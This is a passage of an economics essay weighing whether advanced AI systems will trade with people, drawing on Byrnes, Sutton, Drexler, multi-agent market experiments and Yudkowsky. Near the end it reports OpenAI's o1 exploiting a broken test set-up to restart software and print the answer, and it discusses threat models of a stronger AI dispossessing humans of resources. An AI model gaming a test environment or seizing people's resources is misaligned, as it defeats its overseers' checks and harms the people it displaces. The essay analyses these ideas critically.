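People also can't copy a skill from one head to another. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the file can duplicate them. The author expects an AI that masters contract law to send the relevant weights to another AI, which would gain years of experience in milliseconds. Copying a whole model already works like this. Moving one skill between models that have learned different things is harder, because a skill is usually spread over many weights that also affect other skills. One reader warned that if each copy kept changing its weights as it worked, the copies might become too different to exchange skills, and the only reliable method would be to clone whichever one had learned something important. Another compared weights to software libraries, which are useful to copy but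 take a lot of work to fit into a new program and are sometimes unsafe. Cloning is still far quicker than an apprenticeship, but a company can't automatically combine a copy that has learned law on the job with one that has learned medicine to get a third that knows both.

Much of what an expert knows is lost when she puts it into words for other people. An AI system can give another its complete working record, and the author expects later systems to exchange their internal numerical states instead of using human language. The receiving system still needs compute to process the record and room to hold it.

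Agreements are hard for people to make because they can't see whether others will keep their word. The author suggests that a unified intelligence would need no contracts, prices or money, because it could observe all its parts directly. But in Becker and Murphy's model, easier coordination leads to more specialization, so copies of an AI that coordinate easily might divide their work very finely. Trade among them would end if they had one owner or one set of goals.

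Copies of the same model do not automatically share goals. If a landlord and a tenant each use a copy to negotiate a lease, the copies have to bargain because the people they work for want different things. One reader objected that an AI system with goals of its own would learn to cheat other AI systems, however general its abilities. Others doubted that even a brain is as united as the title implies, since its parts may pursue different objectives and make something like trades.

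The last limit is that a brain can do only one job at a time. A person can't spend the same hour practising both law and medicine. An AI system can run one copy on each job, but both copies need chips, so they still compete for compute. The author says a unified intelligence would share its resources optimally, but using a chip for one job would still mean not using it for another. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which compute can do all valuable work. Compute still has an opportunity cost there, and wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

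Scarcity alone does not force the owner of the compute to trade, though. An owner with ten compute-hours can use six to write reports and four to teach lessons without trading. She has a reason to trade only if someone else can save her some compute or supply something she lacks.

The teacher in the earlier example saves the AI at most 29 seconds of compute per lesson. If every teacher refused to work, the AI would lose only that saving on each lesson, because it could teach the lessons itself. In Emerson's terms, a general system is its own alternative supplier of any skill it has, so it can hire people without depending on them.

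### Why hire a person when you can hire a copy?

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks economists miss this because they sort everything used in production into labour and capital. He argues that these categories carry assumptions that have held so far for people and machines but would fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new trade. This is broader than general-purpose AI as defined here, because it includes physical work. AGI would do the work of a labourer, but factories could make it like any other product.

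Byrnes worked through the consequences in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025). Economists have good evidence that a growing population does not make labour worthless, because people find new productive things to do. They also have good evidence that when demand for a manufactured product grows, makers expand production and learn to make it more cheaply. Both rules apply to AGI, but they imply opposite predictions about its price. If new uses appear faster than new chips, AGI stays expensive and people can still earn good wages. If chip production grows faster than new uses appear, AGI becomes cheap and lowers the wages of anyone who competes with it.

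Byrnes argues that supply and demand for AGI would keep increasing each other, without claiming that either rule must always prevail. A high price would draw investment into making more AGI, and a low price would encourage AGI entrepreneurs to find new uses for it. He concludes that the world economy would grow by far more than 100 percent a year. That conflicts with a third piece of conventional wisdom, that economies never grow so fast, and he thinks economists who accept all three ideas contradict themselves.

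Byrnes guesses, based on estimates of how much calculation a human brain does, that running AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at 2025 prices. A person who did the same work no better could then charge no more than ten cents an hour. Nobody had built such a machine, and his guess is far below the $9.52 an hour that a B200 chip rented for in late 2026. However, rents depend on demand as well as on the cost of making chips, and one chip might do the work of many people. Pay would fall this far if his rule about manufacturing prevailed, but his estimate doesn't show how soon that might happen.

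In the discussion under the January post, Byrnes imagined two roommates, Bob and Alice. Bob is an excellent employee and Alice is better in every way, but Bob still finds a well-paid job because the local economy can use more than one good worker. A reader replied that, compared with AI, most people would be more like someone who struggles to find any job than like Bob. The reader also imagined an economy with a hundred times as many AI workers as people, in which unemployment was only 1 percent but every person was unemployed.

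Bob's job is safe because there is only one Alice. If an employer could get a second Alice for less than Bob's wage, Bob would have to find work that Alices did not do or accept much lower pay. Byrnes makes the same point using the example of a superintelligent chief executive. He says it would not pay extra to hire a moody seven-year-old when it could "hire" another copy of itself, or a different AI model, for less. He finds only one exception plausible, which is work that appeals to human customers because a person does it. He argues that people could not live on that work alone if they spent their earnings on goods from AI producers and had no other source of wealth, because their money would gradually run out.

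The chief executive's choice shows how a general system could do without human specialists even if AI systems never merged into one. But the choice depends on the second copy costing less than the person, including the value its chips would have in other uses. Noah Smith expects compute to be too valuable elsewhere for the copy to be cheaper in many jobs, while Byrnes expects manufacturers to keep making more chips.

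Readers of *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* asked whether shortages might slow the manufacturers down. One mentioned chips, electricity and the difficulty of managing large organizations efficiently. Byrnes replied that designers find ways around a scarce component when the profit is large enough, and that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a computing device as capable as a person, since brains are built from them. He also thought there was plenty of land for solar cells. He added that if one producer became inefficient, others would undercut it, so the market could keep growing.

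These answers concern the long run, but the reader was partly worried about how quickly producers could act on them, since redesigning how computers work might require many steps in sequence. Byrnes's reply about bloated producers also allows for many separate AI companies, which would compete and perhaps trade, so his argument against human wages can hold even if the essay's prediction of one unified mind is wrong.

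### The bitter lesson

The essay's argument that AI systems will merge relies on an idea from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into AI systems, which helps for a while, but these systems eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

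*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* extends this to whole occupations. It says that every few months somebody announces a specialized system that beats the leading general models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and that within months a new general model overtakes it while also improving at everything else. The essay names models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the best at virtually every task AI can do, "with some minor exceptions, eg Go". If so, it makes more economic sense for a developer to put its compute and data into one very large model than to train many different ones.

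In late 2026 a handful of companies still made the strongest general models. This supports only part of the claim, because a ranking of general models doesn't compare them with systems built for a single job. The exceptions are also larger than the word "minor" suggests. Dedicated programs play chess and Go far better than language models do. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which made the great advance in predicting protein structures, was built for that problem, though the essay uses protein folding as an example of a skill that a general AI might pick up and share. These systems learned from material quite unlike ordinary text, such as games a program played against itself or protein structures that laboratories had measured. The author's pattern is much more plausible for work that consists mostly of reading, writing and programming.

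Go also illustrates the difference between Sutton's lesson and the author's conclusion. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It is one of the best examples of a general learning method beating human expertise, but it could only play Go. Sutton's argument favours methods that use a lot of compute, but it does not settle whether developers should apply them to one model or to many.

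A general model can also run a chess program as a tool. It then needs the program but not necessarily the people who wrote it. If anyone can copy the program for free, its makers gain no power from the program being better at chess than the model. But a company that controls the only copy of something equally useful could charge for access or deny it.

### Can one system match every specialist?

To support the idea of a universal intelligence, the author cites two mathematical ideals, Solomonoff induction, which predicts data, and AIXI, which also chooses actions. The author takes from them the idea that one can combine many minds into a single mind almost as good as each of them at its own task. For prediction, a standard result makes this exact. Let each specialist *i* assign a probability *Pᵢ(x)* to a text *x*, and let a generalist average these probabilities with weights *wᵢ* that add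 up to one. The generalist's probability is then at least *wᵢPᵢ(x)*, so

−log₂ *P*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *Pᵢ*(*x*) + log₂(1/*wᵢ*)

The left side is the generalist's total prediction error in bits, and the first term on the right is the specialist's. With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, the generalist's error exceeds the best specialist's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This limit does not grow with the text's length, so the difference is tiny on a long text.

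But the generalist has to run all the specialists to calculate the average, which could take a thousand times as much compute as running the right one. Solomonoff induction averages over every predictor a computer could run, and no real computer can carry it out. The result shows that combining skills need not make predictions much worse, but not that combining them is practical.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) presents a newer theorem about models closer to those in use. The paper divides a model's prediction error into uncertainty that no model could remove and excess loss, which arises when a model treats two situations as the same although they call for different predictions. If a model's excess loss averages zero across an equal mixture of several tasks, it must be zero on each task, because excess loss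 can't be negative. This generalist therefore matches every specialist at the specialist's own task. It also beats any specialist on a wider set of tasks if some of those tasks require a distinction the specialist ignores.

The premise requires a model with enough capacity to store all the distinctions its tasks depend on. A hospital, for example, might have two tasks. Choosing a treatment depends on whether an infection is bacterial or viral, and deciding who must consent depends on whether the patient is an adult or a child. If all four combinations are equally common, each specialist needs to store one bit, or one yes-or-no distinction, while a generalist needs two bits to tell all four apart. If each model can store only one bit, both specialists can do their jobs perfectly, but the generalist must make mistakes on at least one task. With ten independent distinctions, a generalist needs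 ten bits to separate 1,024 kinds of case.

Making models larger helps, but training them on more kinds of work also gives them more distinctions to keep. Dalla Riva therefore treats it as an open empirical question whether a particular model has enough capacity for a particular set of tasks. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the loss is small rather than zero. For a fixed way of grouping situations, the excess on the mixture is the average of the excesses on the individual tasks. An average of 0.01 across a hundred tasks could therefore mean an excess of 1 on a single task and none on the others, in which case a specialist could be much better at that task.

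The theorem covers a single model whose weights stay fixed. That includes mixtures of experts, in which one model sends different inputs through different groups of its weights. Such a model has specialized parts that do not trade, rather like the brain in the essay's title. The theorem does not apply if a developer retrains a separate version for each job, which is one of the ways general models will absorb new work, according to the essay.

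The theorem also doesn't cover tasks outside the mixture. Dalla Riva tested the wider theory on very small models, using translations of three books that included *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text nobody can read. Even a perfect generalist only matches a specialist on the specialist's own task. If the specialist is smaller and needs less compute, a buyer who cares about compute should still choose it. Experiments with specialist agents test this possibility more directly.

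### Whether every job needs its own context

Much of the debate under the essay was about context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier conversation that a model works from. One reader argued that a model, however powerful, has to be given the facts of a particular job, and that this makes it a specialist. Another agreed that the leading models are best at nearly everything, but said they are not best at everything at once, because each test comes with its own context.

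The author replied that these readers had confused two kinds of context. Any worker, human or machine, has to be told which job to do, but this is different from needing the experience to do it well. A person usually has the experience for only one of the two jobs, but the author thinks a single machine could have both and switch between them as needed. This is a good answer to the claim that instructions alone create specialists, because an accountant does not change occupation when she opens a different client's file.

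The argument is less convincing for experience gained on the job, because a model has limited room to store it. A reader pointed out that one copy of a model can paste its context into another's, but the receiving copy's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, eventually fills up. Copies could instead store what they learn in their weights, but new learning can overwrite earlier learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The reader thought this problem might become serious at the scale of the whole economy.

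The author replied that a copy need not pass on everything, since a summary is usually enough. Most people become competent at a new job within six months to three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general knowledge of the profession, which the AI would already have. The rest is mostly who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. The author presumed that researchers would solve forgetting when they worked out how models can keep learning after training, and the argument depends heavily on that prediction. A summary also helps only if the receiving model can use it. In Dalla Riva's framework, a prompt can bring out distinctions that a model with fixed weights can already make, but cannot add new ones.

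The same reader accepted that one model might eventually learn any job quickly, but doubted that one model would ever know all of them at once. The reader guessed that important new contexts will keep appearing at least as fast as models gain the capacity to learn them. The author agreed that the number of possible contexts is practically unlimited, but doubted that real jobs involve an unlimited number of important ones, and thought that betting on job-specific knowledge meant betting against the bitter lesson. Neither offered a measurement. If the reader is right, copies of the same model would know different things and might need one another for a while. But an owner who could retrain any copy for any job within days would not depend on a particular copy for long, and would depend even less on a human specialist who took years to train.

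Private information poses a harder problem for the essay's argument. Another reader noted that a copy working inside a company may see internal documents, users' preferences and other secrets that copies elsewhere cannot, and thought this might bring back the world of many separate agents that the essay rejects. The author did not reply. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case can use the same model, but neither will let its copy share the client's files with the other. Better memory and easier copying would not change that, because the firms have reasons to keep the information separate. A single owner might still gather the knowledge scattered through its own organization, but a general system would have to buy or otherwise obtain whatever outsiders keep secret.

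## The argument that AI systems will specialize too

A general AI system may have to deal with outsiders because they have knowledge or skills it lacks. Every real system has limits on its number of weights, the text it can take in at once and the compute it can use. Some researchers think these limits will lead AI systems to specialize, much as the length of a working life leads people to. AI systems might then need one another even if they no longer needed human specialists.

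### AI as a collection of services

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that advanced AI would look more like a large collection of services than a single mind. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every skill. Customers will keep wanting new services, but developing them can itself be a service that AI systems increasingly provide. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. Together, these services could do anything an artificial general intelligence could, so he saw no compelling practical reason to build one.

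Drexler also thought separate parts would work better. A self-driving car needs to predict what people will do, but a system that learned only from roads would have few examples of a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A component that learned about human behaviour in many settings could serve both the car and other products. He doubted that a developer would gain anything by training one undifferentiated system to drive and make witty conversation, since researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games.

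Drexler pointed out that AI systems can copy skills. A fleet of *N* cars can pool its experience, gathering a given amount in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and every car can download the result. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* uses the same fact to argue that trade between AI systems will end. But easy copying only explains why a million cars would share one driving program, not whether that program should also do other work, such as practising law.

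Language models released over the next few years contradicted part of Drexler's picture, because a single model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers still adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions, and much of AI therefore reaches customers as separate services. But many of those services run on the same few models, so a customer who buys five of them may depend on one supplier.

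The economist Robin Hanson took up Drexler's idea in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He used "lump" for a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split among separate suppliers. Most scholars no longer think unregulated capitalism would merge into a few giant firms, as Marx and Engels expected. Companies tend to do work themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise they usually do better to buy it from other firms. Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern.

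Hanson quoted several critics who thought the lumps might be larger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the lesson of deep learning was that a system trained as a whole, where that is possible, beats one assembled from parts. He expected services to come first, because they need less compute, and a single agent to overtake them later at most tasks. Peter McCluskey thought that dividing a system into modules helps less in machine learning than in ordinary software. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems had a lot of internal structure, and that much larger ones would need more.

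Hanson is probably right that AI systems will have many specialized parts, but one owner can hold them all. A car company that makes its own engines still employs engine designers. How much AI services buy from each other will depend on the costs of coordinating and contracting, as in Becker and Murphy's model, and AI could lower both.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, are more confident. They call the idea of one enormous mind that absorbs all thinking "almost certainly wrong", and expect advanced AI to be plural and social. Their prediction assumes that AI will develop as life did in its major evolutionary transitions. That comparison is weakest on the point most relevant to specialization, because organisms could not copy skills from one another as software can.

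### Why one model might do several jobs worse

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives technical reasons to expect AI systems to specialize. It is a position paper without experiments of its own. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a co-author.

The argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. It then recasts the theorem as a budget problem, in which a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over more and more tasks has less for each, and with infinitely many tasks the share falls to zero. This rules out a system that excels at everything a computer could do. It is much weaker evidence that AI will specialize in the jobs people pay for, because those are finite in number and have a lot in common. Doctors and lawyers, for example,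 both need to read carefully, weigh evidence and do arithmetic.

Suppose a medical model needs 60 units of general knowledge and 40 of medicine, and a legal model needs the same 60 units of general knowledge and 40 of law. A model that does both jobs has to store the general knowledge only once, so it would need 140 units instead of the 200 that two separate models would need.

| | Units stored in total | Units used for each answer |
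|---|---|---|
| Two specialist models | 200 | 100 |
| One general model | 140 | 140 |
| One general model with routing | 140 | 100 |

If no model can hold more than 100 units, the general model has to leave something out, and at least one specialist beats it. If a model can hold 140 units, the general model can match both specialists and takes less storage than the two combined, but it uses 40 percent more units per answer than a specialist does. The general model is therefore cheaper to build than the two specialists but more expensive to use.

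Mixture-of-experts models can save both, because they route each question through only some of their weights. Goldfeder and colleagues take the success of these models as evidence that uniform generality doesn't work. They may be right, but the experts are parts of one model and do not trade with one another.

Training on one task can also damage performance on another, which researchers call negative transfer. Training adjusts a model's weights, and two tasks can require opposite adjustments. If medical examples push a weight up by 1 and legal examples push it down by 3, the average moves it down by 1, and the model gets worse at medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other instead, so their argument is most convincing for tasks that have little in common.

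Proponents of this argument often use the example of folding proteins and folding laundry. They doubt that one system would match a specialist at either task unless it contained specialized parts. They see no conflict with Sutton's bitter lesson, since a system that needs less human knowledge about proteins can still do better by concentrating on them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the related claim that human intelligence is specialized. They say a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, who plays far worse than a program that is fairly easy to write. This is a fair point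 about brains, which cannot grow, but AI developers can buy more chips, so a limit that forces a model to specialize this year may not do so in a few years.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which could learn to beat people at any task they do and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Such a system would be specialized at any moment but could soon switch specialties. A company that owned one would not depend for long on a supplier of legal AI, because its own system could learn law. The paper's case for specialization could therefore hold in an economy where specialists have almost no power.

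### A market of AI agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a market could organize limited AI agents into a group that beats a single agent with every tool. They took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge in an economy is scattered among many people, and that prices let people use that knowledge without a central planner.

Every agent in an experiment is the same language model with a different prompt. The prompt tells the agent when to act and what to do. At each step, the agents that judge themselves suited to the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid in virtual money to the agent that acted just before it. The first agent to act pays the house, and the last one collects a reward if the group succeeds. Whenever an agent acts,

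change in its wealth = reward + next agent's bid − its own bid

Suppose a planner bids 1, an executor that carries out the plan bids 3, and a verifier that checks the result bids 5. If the answer is right and the reward is 8, the planner gains 2, the executor 2 and the verifier 3. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 5 and the other two still profit. But a verifier that keeps paying 5 for bad work goes bankrupt, and the executor then loses its customer, so the losses move back to the agents that caused them.

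Agents also pay a regular rent, so one that never acts runs out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents with slightly altered versions of rich ones, or with bankrupt agents whose prompts it has rewritten to correct their mistakes. The first time a new agent could act, it bids slightly more than its highest-bidding rival, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid then stays fixed.

Qi and colleagues prove that these rules push bids towards the value of the work. Let *V* be the most that any available agent could expect to earn by acting in a situation that keeps recurring, and let *ε* be the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid its rivals. In the long run the highest surviving bid *b* satisfies

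*V* − *ε* ≤ *b* ≤ *V*

An agent that bids more than *V* loses money and disappears. If the highest bid is well below *V*, a good newcomer can outbid it and still profit. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that good newcomers keep arriving.

The same competition leaves the specialists with almost nothing. The top bidder keeps at most about *ε* each time it acts, because an altered copy will soon outbid any agent that keeps more. Like Portugal after Spain arrives, it does valuable work that others could do just as well. The agents could keep more by colluding. Qi and colleagues note that a cartel can survive, or even become a monopoly, if it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out.

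### How the market did against single agents

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. They deliberately limited the agents in the market. In mathematics, each could write only about 50 to 200 words at a time, and in finance each had only one tool. The single agents had no such limits.

| Task | Market | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 model | 57.0% | 51.9% |
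| Mathematics, Gemma 2 model | 45.1% | 44.3% |
| Questions about company filings | 60% | 45% |
| Scientific research questions, best result | 20% | 5% |
| Running a neural network on a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Moving data between clouds, best result (lower is better) | $657 | $930 |

The market won every comparison, but several of the wins are less solid than they look. In mathematics, the Llama agents started at 15.9 percent and reached 57.0 percent after practising on 100 problems. In Qi and colleagues' tests of different market rules, the original rules averaged 43.9 percent, and 57.0 percent was their best run. The single agent scored 51.9 percent, above the market's average but below its best run.

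It is unclear what the 43.9 percent is an average of. In the science experiment, Qi and colleagues averaged over versions of the market saved during training. If they did the same in mathematics, the figure includes early versions that had hardly learned anything, so it understates how well the finished system performs. If they averaged over separate runs, a typical run lost to the single agent by eight points. The single agent's score is also an officially published figure, not the result of a new test, and that agent had no chance to learn from the 100 practice problems. The result shows convincingly that the market improved its weak agents, but not that a group of specialists is normally better than one complete agent.

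The finance test had only 20 questions, so 60 percent against 45 percent means 12 right answers against 9. The market averaged 52.5 percent, or 10.5 right answers. A single agent that could also learn from experience got 10. On the science test, which also had 20 questions, the market's best result was 4 right answers against 1. These differences favour the market, but a few lucky answers could account for much of them.

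The finance experiment also suggests where the improvement came from. Without the auction, the average fell from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, a difference of less than one question. It fell to 33.5 percent when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 percent when it stopped rewriting failed ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from improving prompts by trial and error, which a single owner could do without letting its agents trade.

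### The generalist that failed to take over

In one finance experiment, Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to see whether it would drive out the specialists. Its type multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then fell back to one agent and stayed there. Meanwhile, the number of agents that searched official company filings grew to between five and eight, as did the number that searched the web.

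Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts changed. The filing agents kept making the same few mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year or taking one division's figure for the whole company's, and their prompts became precise instructions for avoiding them. The generalist made many kinds of mistakes, and its prompt became a list of general warnings to break up the question, check every number and compare sources, which made it more careful overall but not especially good at any one task.

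This plausibly explains how a limited prompt can favour specialists, even when they all run on the same model. The market's rules may also have contributed. Because bids never change, the generalist could not raise its own when a new specialist outbid it. The experiment also had only 30 training tasks, and the generalist was a single agent facing several kinds of specialist from the start. A stronger model might follow a long list of instructions without performing worse.

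In the science experiment, by contrast, a later success used fewer specialized agents than an early one. The market began with separate agents for background reading, planning, carrying out the work and checking it. The early success, on a physics problem about superconductors, took ten steps, and a verifier checked the executor's work three times. On a later problem about purifying proteins, a planner, an executor and an agent that wrote up the answer earned full marks in three steps. The market still included verifiers and reading agents, but they judged that they had nothing to add.

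By then the executor had learned to do much of their work. Its prompt had grown from four general instructions to eight, including counting equations against unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original problem. Nine of the eleven successful attempts relied on descendants of one executor. The other late successes still used a reading agent, and one took ten steps and all five roles. But the executor depended less on verifiers as it learned to check its own work, which the argument for generality predicts.

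### When groups of specialists do better

Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, studied the question more abstractly, using simple search programs as agents rather than language models. A group of 2, 4, 8 or 16 agents shares control of 32 variables, and each agent adjusts its own variables to raise a score between 0 and 1. An agent can take account of another agent's variables only if the two are linked. Meluso and colleagues call agents with few links specialists and those with many links generalists. They ran about 1.7 million trials, covering 30 tasks and 18 patterns of links.

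On average, features of the pattern of links shifted performance by only about 0.07 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores varied. When Meluso and colleagues looked at particular kinds of task, the average effect was 0.33 and the largest was 1.84. These larger figures include the effect of the type of task itself, so they don't show how much a group would gain by changing its links. Generalists did better when a task required agents to find new solutions, choose between options or coordinate their actions. When agents had to balance competing aims, the best groups were mostly specialists, with a few generalists to mediate.

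The result also depended on how far an agent could search in one step. These scores compare groups of eight agents with no links to groups of eight in which every agent was linked to all the others.

| Share of each variable's range an agent could search in a step | No links | All linked |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.956 in 11 steps | 0.896 in 14 steps |
| ±1% | 0.937 in 76 steps | 0.873 in 59 steps |
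| ±0.1% | 0.628 in 97 steps | 0.674 in 91 steps |

An agent that searches widely meets many peaks and valleys, and every link makes the search harder by adding variables. Specialists do better in this case because each has a smaller problem to solve. An agent that can take only tiny steps mostly needs to find which way is uphill, and information from the others helps. Meluso and colleagues got similar results with two other search methods, but the pattern for wide searches reversed when agents tried random changes.

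Limits on what an agent can do therefore don't always favour specialists, since the tightest limit in this experiment favoured generalists. The experiment is also weak evidence about trade, because all the agents in a group search equally well and none has a skill that another lacks. The highest-scoring specialists had no links and succeeded by working independently, whereas a surgeon and a farmer specialize because each can rely on the other.

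### What a specialist would have to offer a buyer

Human specialists are hard to replace because they take years to train. The agents in *Economy of Minds* differ only in their prompts, so anyone with the model and an agent's prompt can recreate that agent in seconds. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not be able to learn really new skills if only their prompts change. Specialists with different weights, private data or their own equipment might be much harder to copy, but these experiments did not include them.

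The tasks were also short, and the models were far from the strongest available in 2026. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose weak models for mathematics to see how much the market could add. Meluso and colleagues cite research on language models that found coordination helps less when the individual agents are already capable.

The experiments also don't show that the market used compute efficiently. Every agent has to run the model at every step just to decide whether to bid. The groups had 10 to 17 agents (John 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*), so the model may run more than a dozen times before any agent does any work. Qi told John that the team plans to compare three ways of using the same computing budget: a larger group of agents, a stronger model, and a single model that gets more compute for each problem. That would be a much better test of whether limited budgets favour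 specialists.

A company choosing between a specialist and a leading general model would care most about the cost of a finished job. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a specialist charges $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while a general model charges $0.50 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The company checks every attempt and tries again after a failure. If checking costs *k* dollars, the average cost of a finished job is

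(price of an attempt + *k*) / success rate

When a computer can check the work for almost nothing, the specialist model costs about 13 cents per job and the general model about 53 cents. If each check takes $5 of a person's time, the specialist costs $6.38 and the general model $5.79. The general model becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $2.03. Cheap specialist models are therefore most competitive in work that a computer can test, such as some kinds of programming. Where people have to check the results, it can make sense to pay five times as much for a model that fails less often.

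The owner of a cheaper specialist may still have little bargaining power. If checking is free, a buyer who lost access to the specialist would pay about 40 cents more per job for the general model, so the owner could not raise the price by much more than that without losing the customer. The owner has significant bargaining power only if general models do the job much worse or can't do it at all, and if nobody else can quickly build a similar specialist.

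## The argument that a much stronger system would take instead of trade

The owner of a specialist system that nobody can copy has bargaining power only if the buyer cannot take the system by force. Ricardo's theorem and most of the arguments about scarce compute, general systems and specialists assume that each side keeps its property when they fail to agree. The most pessimistic writers on AI drop that assumption. They accept that a much stronger system could gain by trading with people, but think it would gain more by taking what people have.

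### Sunlight and $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, made this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who thought Earth would be safe because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. If an AI system surrounded the Sun with collectors that caught all its light, leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light. The same share of $170 billion, the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77.18. Arnault can afford to give a stranger $77, but that does not mean he will. A system with no interest in people would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss for their sake.

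Yudkowsky also does not think people could buy the sunlight. He compares that plan to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he would not pay that much while somebody else sold cookies for less. People would be in Portugal's position after Spain enters the market and England stops buying Portuguese wine, except that Portugal would still have its vineyards, while people would lose the sunlight they need to live.

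Arnault only has to ignore the stranger, but the AI system would have to take the sunlight from people who already have it. If doing so put even one part in two billion of its wealth at risk, the sunlight alone would not be worth it. The system would probably face no such risk once it had enclosed the Sun. It might face a serious one while it was still confined to Earth, but Earth would then hold nearly everything it could use, so it would gain most from taking people's resources when people were best able to defend them.

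The argument also depends on the system always having a use for more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such a system because persistence is profitable. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a fault in the test's set-up and used it to restart the software and print the answer. But persisting at a task people had set is very different from wanting all the energy of a star. His commercial argument is better. If one company's system stopped after a modest amount of work, that company or a competitor would build a more ambitious one.

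Yudkowsky accepts that a system that cared about people could keep them alive using little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He thinks people's survival depends on whether the system cares about them, and that neither the size of the solar system nor comparative advantage would protect them if it did not.

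### Horses and conquest

Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee survival, since it did not keep horses out of glue factories when cars arrived. Britain had about 3.25 million working horses at their peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. In the United States, the number of horses fell from around 20 million in 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always some wage at which every British horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed, let alone for breeding more horses. American numbers have since recovered to more than 6 million, probably because people enjoy riding. Today's horses owe their lives mostly to human affection, and Yudkowsky thinks people would have to rely on similar affection from a much stronger system.

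His other example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have profited by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

One critic agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought these examples confused the issue. Horses never traded with their owners, who decided where the horses worked and whether they lived, so Ricardo's theorem never applied to them. The critic imagined a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine. The dictator would still want to divide the work efficiently, so comparative advantage would determine who made what, but the Portuguese might get nothing for it because a conqueror can take both their land and their labour.

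Neither example is a close match for people facing AI. Horses could not own property or organize a defence. Native Americans did both, but European diseases killed so many of them that conquest became much easier. The examples show that one side can dispossess another even when both could gain from trade. Predicting when it will do so requires comparing what it would gain by taking with what it would gain by trading.

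### Hamburgers and cat videos

An online post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, makes that comparison with invented figures. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, she gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

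Trade saves the AI 10 joules, but the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make hers. If the AI would lose only the trade by trying to seize her energy, it does better to try whenever its chance of success is above 10 in 10,000, or one in 1,000. The post puts the threshold at one in 50,000 for a day in which the person could make 100 videos. That seems to be a mistake, because the day's trade would save the AI 1,000 joules and the person's energy would come to a million, so the threshold would still be one in 1,000.

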